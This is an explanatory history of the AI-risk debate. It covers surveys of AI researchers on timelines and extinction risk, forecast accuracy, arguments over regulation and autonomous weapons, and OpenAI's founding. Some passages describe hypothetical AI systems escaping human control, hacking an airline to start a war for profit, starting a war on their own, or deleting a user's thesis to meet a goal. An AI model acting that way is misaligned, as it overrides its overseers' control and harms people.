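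## What did AI researchers expect?

Musk said in 2015 that he was paying for AI safety research because leading AI researchers thought it mattered. In 2018, Etzioni told the audience in Palm Springs that hardly any AI scientists thought people should start worrying. By then several teams had surveyed AI researchers, and each man could have cited some of the answers to support his claim.

Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, had conducted a similar poll in about 1972. He asked 67 computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial.

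### Bostrom's survey

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which includes Michie's result, reports a survey that the two philosophers carried out in 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was working on *Superintelligence*. They asked respondents by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance that a machine could do most people's jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, assuming that science continued without major disruption. Respondents also estimated how soon superintelligence would follow, and divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

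| Group | Replies | Even chance of the machine by | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that | Chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
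| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The dates and the chances of superintelligence are medians, and the last column gives means.

People usually quote the bottom row, but two-thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom ran or hosted. People who attend AGI conferences probably expect AGI sooner than their colleagues do. The most-cited authors are a better guide to the field, although only 29 of them replied. They were less worried, but on average they still put the chance of catastrophe at 8 per cent and gave another 13 per cent to an outcome that was bad on balance.

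### Etzioni's poll

In March 2016, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question poll on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are mostly researchers with long and distinguished records. It quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41 per cent) replied. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose never.

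Etzioni published the result that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He regarded anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted the last two groups, 92.5 per cent of the fellows, as agreeing with him. Brown, who covered the poll for the website Inverse, wrote that it "suggests we have little to worry about".

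But in the same poll, 75 per cent of the fellows expected superintelligence to arrive eventually. A fellow who expected it in 2045 and one who expected it in 3000 would both have chosen "more than 25 years". So would anyone who agreed with the most-cited authors in Bostrom's survey, who gave even human-level machines only a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2050. The poll is therefore compatible with superintelligence within a few decades, though it doesn't show that the fellows expected it that soon.

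Stuart Russell had chosen "more than 25 years", and was annoyed that his answer was used as evidence that he saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Bostrom had asked experts about a threat and Etzioni had not. More than half of the most-cited authors who answered Bostrom had given at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out badly for humanity. Dafoe and Russell added that Bostrom's argument did not depend on an early date, and that he thought the experts' median estimates gave too little probability to later dates.

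Etzioni answered on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and he agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He still thought his data were useful, and he wrote that "time will tell" on the remaining disagreements.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the headline, because Etzioni had no evidence about whether experienced researchers thought superintelligence was dangerous. He did have good evidence that they did not think it was close, which is a fair reply to anyone who said it was.

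### The survey of 2016

When he wrote that reply, Dafoe had already helped to run a larger survey that did ask about danger. In May and June 2016, he and his colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21 per cent, replied. The team offered to pay respondents and did not mention the subject in the invitation, so that the replies would not come mainly from people with strong views about AI risk.

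Their definition was stricter than Bostrom's. "High-level machine intelligence" would exist when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined answers gave this a 10 per cent chance within nine years and a 50 per cent chance within 45, or by 2061.

The average conceals a great deal of disagreement. Respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected such machines in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America in 74. Famous and senior researchers gave much the same dates as everyone else. Slate Star Codex noticed that a few dozen of these experts were completely certain of human-level AI before 2050, although people often said that no serious researcher thought it possible. The researchers do not seem to have known how divided they were. More than half of those asked thought that they disagreed "not much" with the typical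 AI researcher about the date, according to Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*

Martin Ford found the same spread among the best-known people in the field. For his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018) he interviewed 23 of them, including Hassabis, LeCun, Ng, Russell, Bostrom, Brooks and Etzioni, and asked for the year by which AGI would be at least 50 per cent likely. Eighteen answered. Their average was 2099, but their guesses were too far apart for it to be much use as a forecast. Only two let him attach their names to their answers. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the earliest date, 2029, and Brooks gave the latest, 2200.

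### How the wording changed the answers

Grace's team suspected that the way they asked would affect the answers, so they put the question about human-level AI in different ways to different people, chosen at random. Some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen within a given number of years. Some considered all tasks, while others considered all occupations. These are the median answers from AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016):

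| Question | Machines better at all tasks | Machines better at all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 15 | 50 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 40 | 90 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 100 | 200 |
| Chance within 10 years | 1% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 10% | 0.01% |
| Chance within 40 years | 30% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 3% |

Researchers who were asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task gave a date 40 years away. Those who were asked how likely this was within 40 years put the chance at 30 per cent. Only the wording of the question differed, and neither wording is obviously better, so Grace's team averaged the two results.

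The choice between tasks and occupations mattered much more. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that are better at every task must be better at every occupation. The even chance for occupations should therefore come no later than the one for tasks, but respondents put it 50 years later. They also expected machines to be able to replace AI researchers in 50 years, ten years after other respondents expected machines to be able to do everything.

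Grace and her colleagues do not know the reason. One plausible explanation is that the people asked about occupations had just been thinking about lorry drivers, surgeons and shop assistants, and had then tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. People can more easily see what a machine can't do when they have a particular job in mind. If that explanation is right, the later dates may be more carefully considered, but people can also give too much weight to the difficulties of a familiar job.

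Both sides could thus quote the same survey accurately. Musk's supporters could say that researchers saw an even chance of machines surpassing people at everything within 40 years, while Zuckerberg's could say that they saw a 3 per cent chance of it within 50.

### How many researchers saw a danger?

Grace's team asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would one day exist and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes. The median answers included 20 per cent for "extremely good", 25 per cent for good, 10 per cent for bad and 5 per cent for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The team did not publish the share of respondents who gave the worst outcome some probability, but the median means that at least half gave it 5 per cent or more. In the team's 2023 survey, 58 per cent of respondents gave it at least 5 per cent, and 38 per cent gave it at least 10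 per cent.

In 2016 the team also showed respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a capable system with a slightly wrong objective could do great harm. Seventy per cent thought the problem was at least moderately important, and only 11 per cent said it wasn't real. But 63 per cent thought that working on it at the time was less valuable than working on other problems in AI, in line with Ng's view that it could wait.

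Forty-eight per cent of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, and 12 per cent wanted a lower one. Support for safety research does not necessarily mean support for the warnings, because the team's examples of such research included making algorithms easier to interpret, which someone could favour without worrying about extinction.

The 5 per cent figure may be biased. The survey's supporters included Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute, which had received Musk's $10 million, and people who worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that in 2023 the respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of superhuman machines also gave a median probability of 5 per cent to extinction or something similar, so an excess of respondents interested in the subject can't explain the figure.

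A greater difficulty is that people are bad at estimating small probabilities. Someone who thinks "very unlikely, but I can't rule it out" may write 5 per cent when 0.1 per cent would be closer to what they believe. Grace thought any group of scientists who gave such an outcome 5 per cent deserved special notice, but admitted that it "could easily turn out to be misuse of small probabilities or something". Other surveys have produced lower figures, including a median of 2 per cent in 2019. In 2022 a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, while AI experts put it at 3 per cent.

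Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues cite both of those results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports their surveys of 2022 and 2023. They also found that 55 per cent of researchers in 2023 thought people's concerns about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold that view and still see a 5 per cent chance of disaster, if the disaster they have in mind is different from the one the public fears.

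### Forecasts and events

Grace's team repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024, but had not published the 2024 results by the end of October 2025. The 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, about 15 per cent of those the team wrote to.

| Year of survey | Replies | Even chance for all tasks by | Even chance for all occupations by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
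| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reported that a different group of researchers, surveyed in 2019, also gave 2060 as the date for human-level machines. The forecast hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than one year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT. The 2023 team invited authors from more conferences, but the added authors had similar opinions, so the change was probably real. It suggests that researchers were reacting to progress more than predicting it.

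The 2016 survey also included 32 narrower milestones, some with dates early enough to check. Levermore (2023) judged that AI had publicly reached 10 of them by February 2023, close to the 9 or so implied by the researchers' answers. The individual forecasts were less accurate than the total, with errors in both directions. AI had reached only four of the eight milestones that the researchers had given at least an even chance by then, along with six that they had thought less likely. Levermore calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the milestone was reached and 0 if it was not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Giving every milestone a 31 per cent chance would have scored about the same (0.31 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21), though nobody could have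 known in 2016 that 31 per cent of the milestones would be reached by then.

| Milestone | Even chance by, as forecast in 2016 | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at the video game Angry Birds | 2019 | Not by February 2023 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | By February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write simple programs in Python | 2024 | By February 2023 |
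| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 2026 | Between February 2023 and late 2026 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | Between February 2023 and late 2026 |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals | 2059 | Largely, by late 2026 |

Researchers had expected too much of robots and game-playing programs and too little of language models. Their forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. AI matched the best Putnam entrants more than twenty years before the forecast date, and by late 2026 it had solved some of the most famous open problems in the subject. The forecast of 2059 for the survey's theorem-proving milestone was far too late, though a strict judge might say AI had not met it. The milestone required machines to think of the theorems as well as prove them, and people had mostly chosen the famous problems.

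More recent forecasts have also tended to be too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He found that AI experts had underestimated progress and superforecasters had underestimated it even more, while the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. The result favoured Todd's own argument, made in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he counted his own numbers among those that were too slow. His finding also makes the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent less reassuring, since people who underestimate how fast AI improves may underestimate the danger too.

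In the spring of 2026, a panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would succeed four times out of five at software tasks that take human experts 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported a model that could manage tasks of 3.1 hours. The same experts expected AGI, defined as outperforming strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, in 2050 if it came this century, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reports that by November some experts thought superintelligence could arrive in 2027.

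### What the surveys could settle

The 2016 survey was already public when Etzioni said in Palm Springs that the worry was a fringe argument. He was wrong about his own field, since 39 per cent of respondents had called Russell's problem at least very important. But most researchers did not share Musk's view either. Most thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and most saw no urgency. Hassabis was probably the leader closest to the typical respondent, since he wanted people to prepare for machines that he thought were decades away.

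The surveys could not show who was right about the danger. The respondents knew how to build narrow AI, but they had little practice in forecasting, and nobody had experience of controlling something cleverer than people. The dates they gave for machines surpassing people at every task don't bear directly on the control problem either, because such a machine must be better even at folding laundry, whereas a system could escape control with only skill at planning, persuasion and computer code. This difference matters in light of the mistakes of 2016, because AI has turned out to be best at work that doesn't require a body.

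Agreement on the probability would not have ended the dispute either. Musk could have cited a 5 per cent chance of extinction as a reason for immediate regulation, and Zuckerberg could have replied that the same researchers gave good outcomes a 45 per cent chance. They would still have disagreed about how much risk to accept for safer cars and better medicine, a question on which AI researchers have no special authority.

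In 2023, Grace's team asked AI researchers what pace of progress would make them most hopeful for humanity. Slower progress was preferred by 35 per cent, the current speed by 27 per cent and faster progress by 39 per cent. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a different survey, three years later, favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

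## What did each side ask of governments?

In July 2017, Musk called for a public agency to oversee AI, telling US governors that a company that slowed its AI work on its own might lose to its rivals. Most of the big technology companies wanted governments to hold back from regulating AI, and several leading researchers wanted rules only for particular uses of it.

### An agency for AI

Musk proposed a "standard regulatory agency" that would first study what AI developers were doing and, once it understood the situation, write rules to protect public safety, according to the transcript in The Singju Post's *The Future The World & Technology*. The agency could also tell developers to pause until it was convinced that they could proceed safely.

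His first reason was that governments usually create a regulator only after many bad things have happened and the public has protested, and companies then resist it for years. His other reason was competition. If a company's rival is racing to build AI and the company isn't, he said, "they will crush you", and shareholders will ask why it is so slow. He argued that only a regulator could slow "all the teams in the game" at once.

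John Hickenlooper, the governor of Colorado, asked Musk what a group of leaders should do about such a large problem. Musk told him to learn as much as possible first. He gave the example of an AI whose only goal was to increase the value of some shares. It could buy shares in arms manufacturers and then start a war. To do so, it could hack an airline's computers to send a passenger jet over a war zone, then tell the soldiers below that an enemy aircraft was coming. The example illustrates the danger of a badly chosen goal, but an agency that inspected every laboratory in 2017 would have found no system capable of carrying out this plan.

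Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". He said people would want to ban a gas described to them as colourless, odourless and explosive, and then nobody would have natural gas. He asked what the rules would be, apart from "slow down". Musk repeated that insight came first and did not name a rule. He expected most AI companies, though not his own, to complain that regulation would stifle innovation and drive the work to China. He thought they were wrong, because Boeing had not moved to China to escape aviation rules.

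Hickenlooper was more impressed. He later said "you could have heard a pin drop" while Musk spoke, and he began looking into what states could do, according to Connecticut Public's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017). He also said a practical reason to act early is that regulating an industry after it has grown means taking something away from people who already have it.

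The British scholar David Collingridge had described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing course is expensive. Ducey worried about acting in ignorance and Hickenlooper about acting too late. Musk's plan was a sensible response to both worries, since studying AI early would cost little and might show what rules it needed. But it would work only if inspectors could learn about a future danger from the narrow AI of the day. Musk had also decided in advance what they would find, saying that "once there is awareness, people will be extremely afraid, as they should be."

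Musk was not usually fond of regulation. Earlier in the same session, he had told the governors that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody kills them, and recalled old rules that required a person with a lantern to walk ahead of every car. On 2 August, after his public exchange with Zuckerberg, he considerably softened his proposal for a regulator with the power to make every company pause. He said on a Tesla earnings call that insight was different from oversight, and that he wasn't asking anyone to stop developing AI (Korosec, 2017, *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*). The Future of Life Institute (2017) similarly argued that summer that officials should learn about AI before anyone debated whether regulation was good or bad.

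### The case against early rules

Reason's *Elon Musk Is Wrong about Artificial Intelligence and the Precautionary Principle* objected that Musk was asking for the precautionary principle, under which people may not use something new until they have shown that it is safe. Musk's proposal fits that description, since his regulator would let developers proceed only when convinced. Aviation authorities follow a similar rule when they approve a new type of airliner before it carries passengers, but they have learned from decades of crashes and tests what makes an aircraft safe. In 2017 nobody had a comparable test for AI.

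Another objection was that AI is too many different things to regulate. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Oren Etzioni and a co-author quoted a Stanford University panel, which had concluded that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided" because AI has no clear definition and its risks vary greatly from one field to another. This is a strong argument against a single law for spam filters, surgical robots and superintelligence, but a weaker one against an agency that would watch the few laboratories trying to build general AI. Those were the laboratories that worried Musk, though he never told the governors that he would limit the agency to them.

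Etzioni's position changed quickly. In July 2017 he said in Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* that AI needed regulation "like the Pacific ocean needs global warming". By 1 September Etzioni (2017) had proposed three rules in the New York Times, in *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*. An AI system should be subject to the same laws as the person operating it, disclose that it is not human, and not keep or reveal confidential information without permission. He also wanted every AI to have an "impregnable" off-switch. Meeting that demand for a very capable system would require a solution to the control problem.

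In December 2018 Etzioni set out his position more fully in *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, published in *Communications of the ACM*. He wanted governments to leave research alone and regulate applications, such as cars and medical devices, through the agencies that already oversaw them. He thought a single new regulator for AI "would probably be unworkable". He still called Musk an alarmist, but one of his own examples resembled Musk's. In it, an AI asked to free up a fifth of a hard disk might delete an unsaved doctoral thesis, because AI does what people ask "whether or not you like the implications".

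Toby Walsh, a professor of AI in Sydney, also called Musk's remarks alarmist, because most of the 300 researchers he had surveyed thought machines as clever as people were at least 50 years away. Yet he told Discover that Musk was right to want regulation now. Walsh wanted it for "the stupid AI we have today", including biased algorithms, automated weapons and the companies that collected people's medical data. He also thought governments might have to break up Google and Facebook. So people who doubted that superintelligence was near did not necessarily want less regulation than Musk, who was asking for a study before any rules.

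The companies were more united. On 24 October 2017 the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, Intel and Microsoft, released AI principles (Inside Privacy). The council accepted that its members had a duty to design safe systems and reduce bias. It asked governments to "use caution before adopting new laws, regulations, or taxes" and to protect companies' source code and algorithms (quoted in Gizmodo Australia). The companies hoped that showing they could police themselves would help keep regulation away, according to Axios' *Tech companies pledge to use artificial intelligence responsibly*. Their request about source code would also have made Musk's first stage difficult, because an agency would have learned little about AI systems without seeing how they worked.

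Pichai took the same position at the end of 2018, saying people should trust the industry to regulate the use of AI responsibly (*Fears about AI 'very legitimate,' Google CEO says*, The Gazette).

### The founders' letter on weapons

The two sides were much closer to agreement on weapons. Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. Building them takes only narrow AI, so people who thought superintelligence was a fantasy could still fear them. Etzioni's first rule in 2018 was "Don't weaponize AI", and he introduced it by saying that he agreed with Musk on this point.

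Walsh collected signatures for an open letter on the subject and released it at an AI conference in Melbourne on 21 August 2017. At first, 116 founders of AI and robotics companies in 26 countries had signed. The number rose to 126 within days (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*) and eventually to 137 (UNSW, *Open Letter to UN*). AI and robotics companies had never taken a joint position on such weapons before.

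In *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), published by the Future of Life Institute, the founders addressed the countries that belong to the convention, which restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. They asked these countries to "work hard at finding means to prevent an arms race", to protect civilians and to avoid weapons that would make the world less stable. They warned that despots and terrorists could use such weapons and that hackers could turn them to other purposes. "We do not have long to act," they wrote. They did not ask for a ban, and Fortune (2017) noted that the word appeared only in the press release.

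Musk was the only signatory who ran a large American technology company. Hassabis and his co-founder Mustafa Suleyman signed for DeepMind, and Hinton signed as the founder of a start-up that Google had bought. Zuckerberg, Page, Brin and Gates had also founded companies, but they are not on the published list, and neither is Altman. The absence of Nadella and Pichai means less, because the letter was for founders. Many signatories, such as the makers of robotic coffee bars and artificial hands, had no military business to lose. The list includes two Russian and two Chinese companies, but none from Israel or South Korea, where manufacturers had already built weapons that could find targets by themselves.

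A UN group of government experts was due to hold its first meeting on the day Walsh released the letter, but the UN had cancelled it because a few countries hadn't paid their contributions, and the group met in November instead. Campaigners wanted negotiations on a ban to begin by the end of 2018, but after two more meetings that year governments had agreed only on non-binding principles. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the United States and Russia were among those that opposed a treaty.

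In July 2018, more than 2,400 people, including Musk, responded to the lack of rules by pledging to "neither participate in nor support" the making or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Fortune (2018). A few weeks earlier, Google had decided not to renew a Pentagon contract because of protests from its staff.

Governments were still discussing autonomous weapons in November 2026, nine years after the founders had asked for urgent action on them. Agreement was wider on these weapons than on any other part of the AI problem. At a conference in Geneva, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). The countries gave their experts two more years to draft a text and put off deciding whether it would be binding. Campaigners counted 98 countries that supported a binding agreement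 or were open to one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons due*, 2026).

### Competition between countries

On 20 July 2017, five days after Musk spoke to the governors, China's State Council published a national AI plan. Under the plan, China would catch up with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The target for its core AI industry in 2030 was a value of more than a trillion yuan, or about $150 billion.

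On 1 September Vladimir Putin, the president of Russia, told schoolchildren in Yaroslavl that AI brought colossal opportunities and threats that were hard to predict. Whoever led in it, he said, would "become the ruler of the world" (Meyer (2017), *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*). CNAS's *Putin and Musk are right* (2017), an article from a Washington defence think tank, said that national security leaders in the United States and China increasingly held the same view. Putin also promised that if Russia led, it would share its knowledge with everyone, as it did with nuclear technology (IBTimes UK, *'The cause of World War 3'*), but this promise attracted much less attention.

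Musk replied on Twitter on 4 September that competition between countries for superiority in AI was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo". He added that an AI might start the war itself if it decided that striking first was the most likely way to win (The Moscow Times).

Musk had told the governors that companies race because each fears the others, and that a regulator could stop them all. But no regulator has authority over China, Russia and the United States, so his proposal looked inadequate. His answer about Boeing also missed part of the problem, because American rules could let Chinese companies get ahead even if no American company moved abroad. Etzioni made this argument in the New York Times, writing that if Americans slowed down, "nations like China will overtake us". Martin Ford, who told Discover that Musk's long-term fears were legitimate, also opposed immediate restrictions because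 he thought the country must not fall behind.

An example with invented numbers shows why competition makes a slowdown hard, and when it might still be possible. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or slow down. The benefits of AI total 10 points, which the countries split equally if they make the same choice. If only one races, it gets all 10. The chance of a disaster that harms both is 10 per cent if both race, 8 per cent if one does and 2 per cent if neither does. The table gives one country's average result.

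| Cost of a disaster to each country | This country's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Slow down | 4.6 | −1.6 |
| 20 points | Race | 8.4 | 3 |
| 100 points | Slow down | 3 | −8 |
| 100 points | Race | 2 | −5 |

If the penalty for a disaster is 20 points, each country scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 3 points each, although they would have got 4.6 each by slowing down. Only an agreement that punishes cheating could change this. If the penalty is 100 points, a country that expects the other to slow down does best to slow down too, so the two mainly need a way to check on each other. That is difficult because software is much easier to hide than missiles.

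The two sides disagreed about China partly because they disagreed about how dangerous AI was. People who thought a catastrophe unlikely or remote had good reason to expect a race and to want to win it. Given Musk's view of the danger, frightening governments was a reasonable first step, since only governments that feared AI would have a motive to slow down together. But he offered no plan for checking that they had slowed down.

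The Chinese plan also fit poorly with the simpler argument that a country that regulates AI will lose to its rivals. In the plan, the State Council set 2025 as the target for having a first set of AI laws and ethical rules and being able to assess the safety of AI systems. The Council evidently thought a country could regulate AI while trying to lead the world in it.

### What governments did

In October 2016, nine months before Musk spoke to the governors, Barack Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The report agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". It said the best preparation was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had. But it also recommended that the government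 track progress towards agreed milestones and that companies tell the government when one was near. This was close to the first stage of the plan Musk later proposed. A second report, in December, dealt with jobs and recommended better education, retraining and support for workers.

Donald Trump took office a month later. In March 2017 his Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that AI taking people's jobs was "not even on our radar screen" and was 50 to 100 years away. In July, Musk complained that the government lacked insight into AI. His complaint was therefore fair, although the previous administration had left recommendations for gaining that insight.

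Members of both parties in Congress introduced the FUTURE of AI Act on 12 December 2017, but Congress never passed it. The bill defined AGI, which was unusual for legislation, and would have created a committee to advise the Commerce Department on competitiveness, jobs, privacy and bias. The committee would have had to report within 540 days and would have had no power to make rules.

In Britain, a House of Lords committee published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* on 16 April 2018. The committee concluded that "blanket AI-specific regulation, at this stage, would be inappropriate" and that existing regulators should oversee AI in their own fields, much as Etzioni recommended. It also proposed a voluntary code under which nobody would give AI the autonomous power to "hurt, destroy or deceive human beings". By then the government was setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation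 to study AI and advise ministers. The centre was probably the closest any large country came to Musk's first stage, though it worked mostly on present harms.

On 10 May 2018 the White House invited more than 30 companies to a meeting on AI. In *The U.S. Needs a National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence*, published that day, Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, asked for more government research money and access to government data. Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, promised help with research and as few obstacles as possible. He told the executives that the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts".

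Within days, Henry Kissinger, the 94-year-old Republican former secretary of state, took the opposite view in *How the Enlightenment Ends*, an essay in The Atlantic's June 2018 issue. He had become interested in AI after hearing a talk about a computer program that mastered Go. He feared that AI might misunderstand its instructions, change how people think, or reach its goals without being able to explain how. He called human society unprepared "in every way" and proposed a presidential commission of eminent thinkers, warning that unless the effort began soon, it would come too late.

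Kissinger was no better qualified than Musk to judge the technology, but he had spent much of his career on nuclear weapons, which governments had learned to limit by treaty. His essay showed that people who worked on international relations had begun to consider the control problem. It did not change American policy that year. Congress created a commission on AI in August 2018, but its task was national security, including how the United States could stay ahead of other countries.

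| Request | Who made it | Position at the end of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| An agency to study AI and then regulate it | Musk | No such agency; advisory bodies in a few countries |
| Action to prevent an arms race in autonomous weapons | Musk and other founders | Talks and non-binding principles, but no treaty negotiations |
| Rules for particular uses of AI | Etzioni, Walsh | A few, including a Californian law that makes some bots disclose what they are |
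| Caution about new laws | Technology companies | Largely granted in the United States; less so in Europe, where a strict data law took effect in May 2018 |
| Public research money and data | Intel and other companies | Promised by the White House |

On Joe Rogan's podcast in September 2018, Musk said of his attempts to get AI regulated, "I tried for years. Nobody listened." No major government had binding rules for general AI, but his call for governments to gain insight into the technology had gone less unheeded. Officials in Washington and London had begun studying AI before he spoke to the governors or soon afterwards. The companies got more of what they wanted because they had asked for caution about regulation, which a government could grant by doing nothing. Few officials in 2018 thought they knew enough about AI to do much more.

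## What did the companies do about the risks?

Governments mostly left AI to the companies building it, so precautions depended largely on what those companies chose to do. The companies did not keep most of the promises that would have cost them money or weakened their competitive position. The technical research had a more lasting effect, and a method tested in a 2017 experiment later became part of how companies train chatbots.

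### A laboratory to compete with Google

OpenAI began with the assumption that nobody could stop AI. On 25 May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing it, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. *OpenAI Email Archives* compiles these and other emails released in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

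A month later Altman proposed that five people should govern the project: himself, Musk, Gates and two other technology billionaires. The five would decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world" when that was unclear. He also wanted safety to be "a first-class requirement". Musk replied, "Agree on all." In November Altman planned a bylaw that would require the board's consent before anyone could release a technology that might endanger humanity.

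The founders announced OpenAI on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs, Ilya Sutskever as research director and Greg Brockman as chief technology officer. OpenAI (2015) said that funders had committed $1 billion. The figure was Musk's idea. Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. According to *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024), the non-profit actually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

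OpenAI's founders originally said that AI should be spread as widely and evenly "as is possible safely", according to the text Conn (2015) reproduced on the day of the announcement in *OpenAI Announced*. The version now on OpenAI's website omits "safely". OpenAI also removed the word from its mission statement, according to Gioino (2026) in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*.

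Some people thought that spreading AI widely was itself unsafe. In January 2016, someone whose name is redacted in court papers warned Musk that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the risk. Sutskever told his co-founders that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that sharing all the science was the right strategy for the time being, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk answered, "Yup." OpenAI's announcement three weeks earlier had not mentioned recruitment or an end to openness.

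A second laboratory like OpenAI makes the world safer if the worst outcome is Google alone controlling a superintelligence, but more dangerous if the worst outcome is a race that leaves no time for safety. One reader of the emails argued that OpenAI had dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind previously had no real competition. The founders seem to have worried much more about Google than about the race. Musk wrote in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news. In 2026 he told the court that OpenAI existed because of his argument with Page.

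### The quarrel over money and control

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not be enough. Sutskever told Musk in June that a laboratory now needed 10 to 100 times more computing power than before to be competitive. On 12 July he listed what OpenAI needed to build "safe AGI": the best results in the field every year, 5,000 graphics processors, up from 600, a staff of 200 by January 2020, up from 55, and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Nothing on the list was about safety, although parts of the published email are blacked out.

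The processors would have cost at most $18 million in the first year, which donors could afford, but Sutskever expected spending to grow exponentially. If it had grown tenfold each year, for example, the bill would have reached up to $1.8 billion two years later. He thought AGI would need less than $10 billion of hardware in total.

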